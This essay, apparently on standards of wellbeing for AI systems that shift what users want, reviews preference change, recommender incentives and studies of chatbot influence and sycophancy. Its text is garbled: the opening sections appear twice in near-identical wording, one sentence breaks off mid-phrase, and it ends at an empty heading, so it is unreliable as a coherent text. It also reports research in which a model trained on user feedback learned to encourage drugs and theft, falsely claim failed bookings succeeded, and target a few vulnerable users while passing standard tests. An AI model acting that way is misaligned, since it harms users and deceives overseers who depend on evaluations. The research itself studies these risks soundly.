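# Standards of human wellbeing for AI systems that shape what users want

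## The choice of a standard and why it cannot be avoided

A standard of wellbeing is a test for judging whether a person's life is going better or worse. Doctors, teachers and governments all use one, often without stating it. Designers of AI systems need one too. Their systems recommend what people watch and read, advise them on decisions and do part of their work, and there is evidence that what people attend to, feel and choose shifts as they use these systems. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews some of that evidence. If a designer judges such a system by whether its users get what they want, the system has helped to produce the wants it is judged by. Some of those wants may be better than the ones they replaced, and some worse. To tell which, the designer needs a view of what is good for the user, even if that view is only that the user's wants at one particular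 time should decide.

### What is good for a person

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself. Money is good for most people, but only because of what it buys. Wellbeing also differs from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to a development charity, which may be morally good and good for the recipients, though it is an open question whether it was good for the donor. Wellbeing can also be high at one time and low over a whole life, or the reverse. Some philosophers think that order matters too, so that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even if the total wellbeing is the same.

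There is no agreement on what wellbeing consists in. Four families of theory bear on AI systems:

- **Preference satisfaction.** A person's life goes better the more they get of what they want. Refined versions count only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Welfare economists favoured this family partly because they can observe choices, whereas pleasure is hard to measure.
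- **Felt experience.** On the best-known version, hedonism, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Getting what you want matters only so far as it makes your experience more pleasant.
- **Lists of goods.** Certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better, and on most versions they do so even for someone who does not want or enjoy them.
- **Developed powers.** Aristotle's word for living well is *eudaimonia*, which translators often render as "flourishing". On accounts that follow him, a person flourishes by exercising developed human powers well over a life: reasoning, skill, feeling, choice, friendship.

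Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into the three kinds that Derek Parfit set out in 1984: hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes this taxonomy in order to argue against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the three kinds and treats Aristotelian views as objective list theories. But it also distinguishes which things are good for people from what makes them good, which gives a reason to separate Aristotelian views from bare lists. A theorist of wellbeing has to state both, and a bare list states only the first. An Aristotelian who lists knowledge can also explain that acquiring it develops human nature, and a designer can apply that explanation to cases nobody thought of when drawing up the list.

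A designer cannot learn from any of the four what a system may do to people. A person can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism, meaning interfering with or overriding someone's choice for their own good. Acting on a judgement that a user's life is going badly needs a justification beyond the judgement itself.

### Preferences, and changes in them

To prefer something is to rate it above something else. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preferences from desires, which have a single object. A smoker can desire a cigarette and still prefer, on balance, not to smoke. People's preferences don't always concern their own wellbeing, since they also prefer things for the sake of others or out of loyalty to a tradition.

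A preference profile is a person's ranking of outcomes at one time, treated as complete and settled. Complete means that for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real people rarely meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone choosing among five objects who knows which she likes best and so has no need to rank the other four. People may never settle some comparisons, such as whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Kanwal and Tran add that wants come in layers, from momentary urges through practical goals to a person's sense of who they are and their most general values, and that these layers can conflict. A profile is therefore a simplification that makes the arithmetic possible but leaves out some of the person's conflicts.

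A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. An addict who wants not to want the drug has one. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a person with racist instincts who wishes to be rid of them. They also discuss preferences about how preferences form. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera from a patient friend but object to acquiring the same taste from subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference about one's wants should not automatically override a strong want.

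"Preference change" here means a change in what a person values. People often say that their preferences have changed when only their beliefs have. A commuter who always takes the train hears that it is cancelled and takes the bus. She still wants to get to work quickly, and the news explains why she now chooses differently. If she takes the bus because she has come to enjoy slow journeys for their own sake, her values have changed. Changes in belief and changes in value can be hard to tell apart in practice. A man who receives a medical diagnosis learns facts about his liver and may also come to care more or less about his career. From a log of his clicks before and after, we could tell only that he chooses differently.

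### Why "give users what they want" is incomplete

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to people's values, and much of it treats those values as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "preferentist" approach. Under this approach, a system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and the preferences are generally assumed to be complete and unchanging. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants follow the same pattern, aiming to satisfy whatever preferences they currently infer.

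If preferences stayed fixed, "give people what they want" would be a complete instruction in principle, because the designer could find out how a person ranks the options and have the system aim for the top of that ranking. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show how the instruction fails when preferences change. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Both requests are hers, so "give Alice what she wants" does not settle which one the assistant should follow.

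So far, Alice may have changed her mind on her own. In the second half of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about health produced more satisfaction than encouraging good habits. So the assistant soothes her, and she ends up eating badly, free of guilt and sincerely pleased with the service, an outcome that would have horrified the Alice who made the first request.

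The same gap appears in the mathematics. Engineers commonly score a system's behaviour over $H$ steps by adding up rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $R$ is the person's numerical rating of what happens when the system takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and situation $s_{t+1}$ follows. Carroll and colleagues write it as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's state of mind at the time of rating. Because the system's actions can change $\theta$, the sum has no definite value until someone chooses which $\theta$ to use. The designer could use the person's initial preferences, from before the system acts; their real-time preferences, with each step rated by the person as they are at that step; or their final preferences, from after the system has acted.

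Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action comes out best under every state of mind that the person could reach. (Their $\theta$ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the problem they describe is somewhat wider than preference change in the sense above.) They also observe that one can keep all the numbers in such an example, change only the story around them, and find that influence which had looked sinister now looks welcome. This seems to me-free point of the formal work: 

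## The choice of a standard and why it cannot be avoided

A standard of wellbeing is a test for judging whether a person's life is going better or worse. Doctors, teachers and governments all use one, often without stating it. Designers of AI systems need one too. Their systems recommend what people watch and read, advise them on decisions and do part of their work, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects studies suggesting that what people attend to, feel and choose shifts as they use these systems. A designer who counts such a system a success whenever its users get what they want is therefore judging it by wants it helped to produce. Some of those wants may be better than the ones they replaced, and others worse. To tell which, the designer needs a view of what is good for the user, even if it is only the view that the user's wants at one particular time should decide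 the matter.

### What is good for a person

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself. Money is good for most people, but only because of what it buys. Wellbeing also differs from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of someone who donates to a development charity. The gift may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but whether it was good for the donor is still an open question. Wellbeing can also be low at one time in a life that is good overall. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even if the total wellbeing is the same.

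Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is, and four families of theory are relevant to AI systems. According to preference-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes better the more they get what they want. Refined versions count only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. According to theories of felt experience, wellbeing depends on how life feels to the person living it. Hedonism, the best known of these, equates wellbeing with the balance of pleasure over pain, so getting what one wants matters only if it makes experience more pleasant.

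Other philosophers list goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that on most versions of the theory make a life better even for someone who does not want or enjoy them. Aristotelian accounts start from *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for living well, often translated as "flourishing". In these accounts, a person flourishes by exercising developed human capacities well over a lifetime, including those for reasoning, skill, feeling, choice and friendship.

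Theories of wellbeing are usually divided into three kinds, which the philosopher Derek Parfit in 1984 called hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes this taxonomy in order to argue against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the three kinds and classes Aristotelian views as objective list theories. But there is a reason to treat Aristotelian views separately, because a bare list only identifies which things are good for people. An Aristotelian who puts knowledge on the list can also explain that it belongs there because acquiring it develops human nature, and a designer can apply that explanation to cases nobody thought of when drawing up the list.

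A designer cannot work out what a system may do to people from a theory of wellbeing alone. A designer who judges that a user's life is going badly still needs a separate argument for acting on that judgement. A person can hold a very demanding view of the good life and also oppose all paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding someone's choice for their own good.

### Preferences, and changes in them

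A person who has a preference rates one thing above another. A desire has a single object, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. A smoker can desire a cigarette and still prefer, on balance, not to smoke. Preferences don't always concern the wellbeing of the person who has them, because people also prefer things for the sake of others or out of loyalty to a tradition.

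A preference profile is a person's ranking of outcomes at one time, assumed to be complete and settled. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real people rarely meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the case of someone choosing among five objects who knows which she likes best and has no need to rank the other four. People may never settle some comparisons, such as whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Kanwal and Tran add that wants come in layers, from momentary urges through practical goals to a person's sense of who they are and their most general values, and that these layers can conflict. A profile makes the arithmetic possible but hides some of this indecision and conflict.

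A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. One example is an addict who wants not to want the drug. Another, from Franklin and colleagues, is a person with racist instincts who wishes to be rid of them. People also have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera from a patient friend but object to acquiring the same taste from subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong want.

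People often say their preferences have changed when only their beliefs have. Suppose a commuter who always takes the train hears that it isn't running and takes the bus. She still wants to get to work quickly, and this goal and the news fully explain her new choice. If she switched because she had come to enjoy slow journeys for their own sake, facts about the timetable wouldn't explain it. That would be a preference change, a change in what she wants or values. The two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart in practice. A medical diagnosis gives a man facts about his liver and may also change how much he cares about his career, but a log of his clicks before and after would show only that he chooses differently.

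### Why "give users what they want" is incomplete

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with people's values, and much of it treats those values as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "preferentist" approach. Under this approach, a system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and the usual methods assume that those preferences are complete and unchanging. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants likewise take whatever preferences they currently infer as their target.

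If preferences stayed fixed, the instruction to give people what they want would be complete in principle. The designer would find out a person's ranking of outcomes and have the system aim for the top. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use an example to show how the instruction fails when preferences change. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Both requests are hers, and "give Alice what she wants" does not settle which the assistant should follow.

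So far Alice may have changed her mind on her own. We then learn that the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and that it soothes her worries about health because this produces more satisfaction than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly, free of guilt and sincerely satisfied, an outcome that might well horrify the Alice who made the original request.

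The same gap appears in the mathematics. Engineers commonly score a system's behaviour over $H$ steps by adding up rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $R$ is a number for how well the person rates what happens when the system takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and situation $s_{t+1}$ follows. Carroll and colleagues write it as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's state of mind when rating. Because the system's actions can change $\theta$, the sum has no definite value until somebody chooses which $\theta$ to use. The designer could use the person's initial preferences, from before the system acts, their real-time preferences, where the person rates each step as they are at that step, or their final preferences, from after the system has acted.

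Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no course of action is best under every state of mind $\theta$ that the person could reach. Since $\theta$ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, the problem is somewhat wider than preference change in the strict sense. They also observe that changing only the story around such an example, while keeping all the numbers the same, can make influence that had looked sinister look welcome. The formal description alone may therefore not determine which $\theta$ is the right one, and the designer has to make that judgement on other grounds.

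Kanwal and Tran argue that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with people whose moral preferences shift over time, suggests that an AI system should take account of legitimate changes and might ignore illegitimate ones. This seems right, but anyone who sorts changes this way is already applying a standard, either of the person's good or of how a change ought to come about.

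The designer could perhaps let the user choose at the outset how the system should treat her. There are good reasons to do this, but it gives her initial preferences authority over all later ones, which is itself a contested standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should conform to the norms of its role, an ideal of what a good assistant does, instead of matching preferences. Whoever writes those norms will still have to decide what good assistance is for someone like Alice.

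### Doing nothing

Kanwal and Tran consider it implausible to aim for a system that leaves people's wants alone, though a cautious designer may want to build one. They reason that any system that structures an interaction makes some actions easier and others harder, and that people learn what to want partly from what they can easily do.

People's wants change even when an AI system does nothing. Carroll and colleagues treat inaction as one possible policy, in which the system takes an empty action at every step. Under that policy, a person's evaluations still develop, as Alice's would in response to her friends, her moods and the advertisements on her street. Carroll and colleagues use this development as the baseline for defining influence. A system influences someone when that person's evaluations develop differently from how they would have under inaction. The baseline may not be good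 for her, however, and some products are meant to influence their users. People use educational assistants and therapy chatbots in the hope of changing.

A designer may be less to blame for withholding a benefit than for imposing a change. This is a serious reason for restraint, especially when nobody can predict the change well. But the designer still has to justify restraint against what the user loses by it, and that requires a standard just as intervention does.

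### Nadia's year

An invented case lets us compare the standards on the same facts. Its numbers are also invented, so they are not evidence of how real assistants affect writers.

Nadia wants to become a good writer. For one year, her AI assistant can follow one of three policies. Under ghostwriting, it writes her pieces from her notes and she publishes them under her name. Under coaching, it sets her exercises, criticises her drafts and leaves the rewriting to her. Under plain help, it answers her questions and corrects mistakes when she asks, without taking over the work or trying to teach her.

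Ghostwriting and coaching each change what she wants. After a year of ghostwriting, she cares about a steady flow of finished pieces and has little interest in writing them herself. After a year of coaching, she cares about working out her own sentences, and a piece someone else wrote for her has almost no appeal. New information does not explain either change. Plain help leaves her wants unchanged. This is a simplification, since a real person's wants would drift over a year anyway.

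The table shows how Nadia would rate a year under each policy, out of 10, from each outlook.

| Nadia's outlook | Ghostwriting | Coaching | Plain help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| After ghostwriting | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| After coaching | 1 | 9 | 4 |

Each row applies one set of Nadia's preferences to all three policies, including the two she did not live through. There is no row for Nadia after plain help because her ratings would be the same as her initial ones. She initially rates coaching at 4, even though she wants to write well, because she is rating the whole year and at the outset she also dislikes criticism and wants her evenings free. The highest rating in each row falls under a different policy, so the case is normatively ambiguous in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

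A preference profile would show only that initial Nadia ranks plain help above ghostwriting and ghostwriting above coaching. Ratings out of 10 also assume that someone can measure how strongly she prefers one to another, which economists have long debated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Vilfredo Pareto, lacking an accurate measure of pleasure, urged social scientists to stick to rankings, and how later theorists built numerical scales for the strength of preferences. Comparing one row with another also requires assuming that a 9 from Nadia after ghostwriting means as much as a 9 from Nadia after coaching. The case includes this assumption because some of the standards cannot be applied without it.

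Nadia's ability to write without the assistant is scored on a separate ten-point scale. It starts at 4, and after a year it is 2 under ghostwriting, 7 under coaching and 4 under plain help. Nadia does not give these scores herself, and how they bear on her wellbeing depends on the theory. For someone who measures wellbeing by preferences, her ability matters only as far as she wants it, and for a hedonist, only as far as it affects her experience. For an Aristotelian, or anyone whose list of goods includes skill, the gain or loss matters in itself.

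## How AI systems change what people want

The change in Nadia's preferences is an assumption of the example. The designer of a real assistant or feed has to find out whether the system changes its users' preferences, by how much and by what route. Researchers have studied four routes: the selection of what people see, the ratings displayed beside it, advice and flattery in conversation, and training that rewards a system for making its users easier to please. Many of the experiments measure a belief, a rating or a choice within minutes, and few follow people's values over months. The evidence that AI systems influence people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they change people's lasting values.

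### Influence, and reward for influence

Every recommender system, the software that picks what appears in a feed or an online shop, somewhat influences its users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some recommenders also score better when those preferences shift. A myopic recommender optimises for the next click, but reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, can produce one that optimises for engagement over many steps. Such a recommender may get more engagement by first moving users towards tastes that are easier to serve, perhaps because there is more content for those tastes or because people who hold them engage more. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the training favours whatever raises the score.

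A designer can look for such a reward in the scoring rule. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) reproduces a simplified rule for ranking posts on a social media feed. It adds the probabilities that the user will like, comment on and share a post, weighted by 1, 3 and 10 respectively, plus 4 times the expected viewing time, and subtracts penalties for fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. The rule has no term for a change in the user's preferences. If engineers train a system to maximise this score over a long period, a change of taste that leads to more sharing counts as a success, regardless of what the user would have thought of it beforehand. Brown's own objection is that clicks and shares are poor evidence of second-order preferences, so a feed built on them keeps showing people things they wish they didn't want.

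The remedy depends on whether the system gains anything when a display sways people. If it doesn't, the designer can change the display. If it does, training may produce another way to sway people after the designer removes the first.

### What the feed shows

A feed determines which options people see, and people come to like some of what they choose. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, an effect that is most common when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which preferences shape behaviour, which in turn creates new preferences. They add that people tend to prefer activities they find easy. This could explain why Nadia likes writing less after a year of ghostwriting, as she may have become worse at it.

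Carroll and colleagues tested this route on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, whereas researchers know a simulated user's preferences exactly. In their model, a user's taste and an item are both directions, like compass bearings, and engagement is high when the two point the same way. The users' tastes all started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users more predictable when their tastes were around 80 degrees, and much more predictable around 270, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those tastes. Tastes changed according to a model from economics, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be able to satisfy.

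The researchers then scored the same recommendations by three sets of preferences. The figures are total engagement per run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Real-time preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender did best when judged by the preferences users had at each moment, but its choices were worth about nothing when judged by the preferences users started with. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less far, so a designer cannot remove this influence just by making a system myopic.

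The last column stands in for a world without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues showed users random selections and called the resulting drift "natural", while admitting that this only approximates how people would develop if they could see and consider everything. They measure how far a system departs from a change they trust with

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

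where $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$, $u_t$ is the user's preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preferences the user would have had under the trusted change. The product of item and preferences is engagement. If the trusted change is no change at all, $D$ is the first column of the table minus the second: 7.57 for the long-run recommender, 3.72 for the myopic one and −0.93 for the one with the penalty. An ordinary distance can't be negative. This one can, because it compares how well the items suit two sets of preferences and doesn't measure how far apart those sets are.

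The penalised recommender predictably did well on the second and third columns, because they were added to its reward. In exchange, it got about 30 per cent less engagement than the long-run recommender, which a company might not consider the "slight expense" the paper describes. The researchers also chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would gain by shifting tastes, and they say that not every real setting is like this. They showed that an ordinary objective can create an incentive to shift tastes and that ordinary training can produce a recommender that acts on it. A simulation can't show how often this happens to real users.

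They also offer designers a forecasting method. A model trained on logs of what users saw and chose predicts how preferences would develop under a recommender that has not been deployed. In the simulation, the forecasts ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one. The model predicted that the unpenalised long-run recommender would score 1.28 by initial preferences, but the true score was −0.08. A designer could use such forecasts to compare candidates, but they would not be enough to justify releasing one, since even the best candidate may change people's preferences a lot.

 

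### Displayed ratings

Many sites show a prediction of how much the user will like something. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review a series of experiments, most of them their own, on how these predictions affect people in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reported the first three laboratory experiments in the series, two of them on television programmes. In the basic design, participants see a predicted rating that the experimenters have raised or lowered, watch or listen to the item, and then rate it themselves. On a five-star scale, moving the prediction by one star moved participants' own ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect appeared with films, television, songs and jokes.

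The star rating also affected what people would pay. In one set of experiments, participants named a price for songs, between 0 and 99 cents, after listening to a sample. An extra star raised their offers by almost 20 per cent. This makes it less likely that participants were just being agreeable when they filled in a form.

The bias seems to come from the rating itself. When the researchers told people that a list contained top picks but showed no ratings, they found no discernible effect on later judgements. They also tested seven ways of displaying ratings. Graphical displays produced less bias than numerical ones, but none of the seven removed it.

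These experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, but they measure only how much a participant says she likes one song shortly after hearing it. She may have treated the prediction as information about the song's quality, which would change her belief about the song but not her taste in music. Adomavicius and colleagues also note that researchers have hardly studied whether the effect lasts, even for a day.

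For a designer, the more immediate problem is that these ratings go back into the system as data. If a system predicts one star too high, the user's own rating moves about a third of a star towards the prediction, so the measured error is 0.65 stars instead of one. This makes user ratings a poor check on any system that shows its predictions before users rate.

### Advice and flattery

A chatbot can give reasons, respond to objections and choose its tone, so it might be expected to influence people more deeply than a star rating does. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim of this kind in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Their 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly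 instructed to shift the rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 people, the rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings in the control cases showed no significant change. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers take this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

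These results call for caution, partly because only 47 people returned for the follow-up. The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between the two later ratings was not statistically significant. A more serious problem is that the chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. People who give a high or low rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time anyway, and the control cases would hardly show this because they averaged close to the midpoint. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a larger study that assigned the direction of the argument at random would be a better test.

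A changed rating of one case is also weak evidence that a moral value has changed. The chatbot may have brought up excuses or consequences that the participant had not considered, which would change her view of the manager but not her view of favouritism. Views on punishment shifted much less consistently, which fits a change confined to the question under discussion, though people may also judge wrongness and punishment in different ways.

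*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found a much shorter-lived effect. After people had used a language model as a thinking partner, the priorities they reported moved towards more personal concerns, even though the conversation had not named any values or promoted any position. The shift was about as large as those researchers produce by deliberately targeting values. It was strongest straight after the conversation and had weakened by the next task. The effect seems to change which values come to mind more than which values people hold, but a decision made while it lasts could still be permanent.

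Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured whether people preferred to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI. In two experiments, participants stated their choice and then talked for five minutes with a randomly assigned partner, either another participant or a chatbot. The final samples included 529 people who talked to a chatbot and 415 who talked to a person. Talking to the chatbot made people more willing to choose one afterward, including those who had asked for a human.

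The researchers then ran a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to a chatbot every day for 28 days. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The study was unusually long and large for research on chatbots and preferences. However, every group used the chatbot, so the study can compare kinds of conversation but cannot show how the same people would have changed without a chatbot.

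Part of the shift may also be a change in belief. Before the experiments, participants expected human listeners to be more supportive than AI (by 0.43 standard deviations) and more judgemental (by 0.71). Someone who learns that a chatbot is more supportive than she had assumed will choose it more often, even though she still wants a supportive listener. Shi and colleagues suggest that experience may update people's beliefs in this way. If someone instead comes to care less about being heard by a person, her preferences have changed. Asking people whom they would choose next time does not distinguish a change in belief from a change in preference.

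Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, could change what users want by making other people seem less pleasant to deal with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports such a result in its title. In the longest study, researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal problems they chose. The outcome concerns how human contact feels. Someone may find her friends more tiring without valuing friendship any less, though that feeling could be how a preference starts to change.

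Other research on flattery has measured its effect on beliefs over a few minutes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule with a chatbot's help and tested whether flattering feedback made them more confident in their answers. The typical participant finished in 5.4 minutes. This kind of experiment can detect overconfidence, which matters a good deal for advice, but it was not designed to detect a change in values.

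The degree of sycophancy also matters, because results from chatbots made deliberately sycophantic may overstate the effects of ordinary ones. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), researchers rated chatbots from 1 to 9 for flattery and for agreement with the user across 30 tasks. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 that they had made deliberately sycophantic scored higher than any other model in the comparison.

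### Training on user feedback

In these experiments, a person decided what the chatbot should do to people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to manipulate if its developers rewarded it only for pleasing users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

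Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In a third setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and then rated the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks to get more of them to do it.

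Only the third case comes close to the problem Nadia illustrates. In the first, the model encourages an existing want, and in the second, it creates a false belief. In the third, it helps bring about the choice that leads to higher ratings, although Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

Their finding about minorities is probably the most useful to a designer. The researchers made only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement and gave the model background details about each user. The model learned to recognise those users and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

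The remedies the researchers tried only partly worked. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even up to 75 per cent of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking case it stopped the model from lying and led it to talk users out of booking instead. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Designers therefore shouldn't take a system's stated concern for the user as evidence that it meets any standard of the user's good.

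No real person took part, and the models are old and small by present standards. The researchers saw the same pattern in other models of the time with up to 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They also argue, plausibly, that the result needs only a small group of real users who reward bad advice. Later work has turned to real users and released models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time among the models it compared. That is some reassurance about the average conversation, but behaviour aimed at 2 per cent of users would not show up in an average.

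### Comparing users with people who did not use the system

To find out whether a system changes preferences, a designer should measure them before and after use, and do the same with similar people who did not use it. The estimate is the users' change minus the change in the control group:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{users}} - (\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

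After a year of using a ghostwriting assistant, Nadia's rating of ghostwriting has risen from 5 to 9. In this hypothetical case, her wants would otherwise have stayed the same, so the assistant caused the whole four-point rise. With real writers, a designer would have to compare them with similar writers who had no assistant. If those writers' ratings had also risen by one point, perhaps because they were tired of deadlines, the assistant would account for three of the four points. The designer should assign the assistant at random, because people who seek one out may already be losing interest in writing.

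A study's control group determines which effect it measures. In the three-week sycophancy study, comparison with the group that had no chatbot shows the overall effect of using one, and comparison with the group that had a neutral chatbot isolates the effect of flattery. But participants without a chatbot had nothing to do between the first and last surveys, so some of the difference could come from having a regular task and reflecting on personal problems. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) dealt with this by having the control group play word games for 21 days while the others talked to Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers also surveyed participants again four weeks after the study ended.

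A follow-up like that is needed to tell a passing mood from a settled preference. *Deflecting the Value Compass* warns that a questionnaire given straight after a conversation may pick up whatever the conversation brought to mind. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people's stated preferences depended on the wording of the question and on whether they had to choose, rate or set a price, so both groups should answer the same questions in the same form. The questions should cover general values and long-term goals as well as momentary wants, because one can change without the others. People may also choose differently because their beliefs have changed, so the designer can give both groups the same accurate facts before the final questions and see how much of the difference remains.

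Large changes in a few users may barely move the average. If a system moved 2 per cent of its users by four points on a ten-point scale and left the rest alone, the average would move by 0.08 points, which most studies would miss. The designer therefore has to look at the spread of individual changes as well as the average, and separately at the users who are most dependent on the system or most easily led.

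## Judging by preferences at a chosen time

The most obvious way to judge an assistant is by whether its user gets what she prefers. Many designers start from this standard, with good reason.

A preference standard leaves the user in charge. Nadia knows better than a software company how much she minds criticism and how much she values her evenings. Even when she misjudges, it is her life, and a designer who overrules her has to explain what gives him the right. The standard also doesn't require him to define a good life, so a monk and a day trader can use the same assistant without the company deciding which of them lives better.

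There is a practical advantage too, because people's choices leave a record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are critics of the approach, but they explain well why it attracts engineers. Economists use "revealed preferences" for the preferences that an observer infers from what someone chooses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, among others, proved that if a person's preferences obey certain rules of consistency, a single numerical scale, a utility function, can represent them. Engineers then allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often, though not always:

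$$P(c)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the person chooses option $c$, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility she can expect from it, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero and comes closer to always choosing the best option as it grows. Given enough choices, a system can estimate $U$. Both recommenders and chatbots rely on versions of this method.

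According to *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), economists also argue that if people's wellbeing rises as they satisfy their preferences, an analyst can use preference satisfaction as a stand-in for welfare when comparing policies.

A defender of the standard can admit that people choose imperfectly and claim only that their preferences are a better guide to their good than anyone else's opinion, which is often true. But the defender also assumes that each person has one set of preferences to follow. Nadia's preferences may change over a year with an assistant, and a designer who wants to respect her authority then has to decide whether to follow her earlier preferences or her later ones.

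### A model in which preferences change

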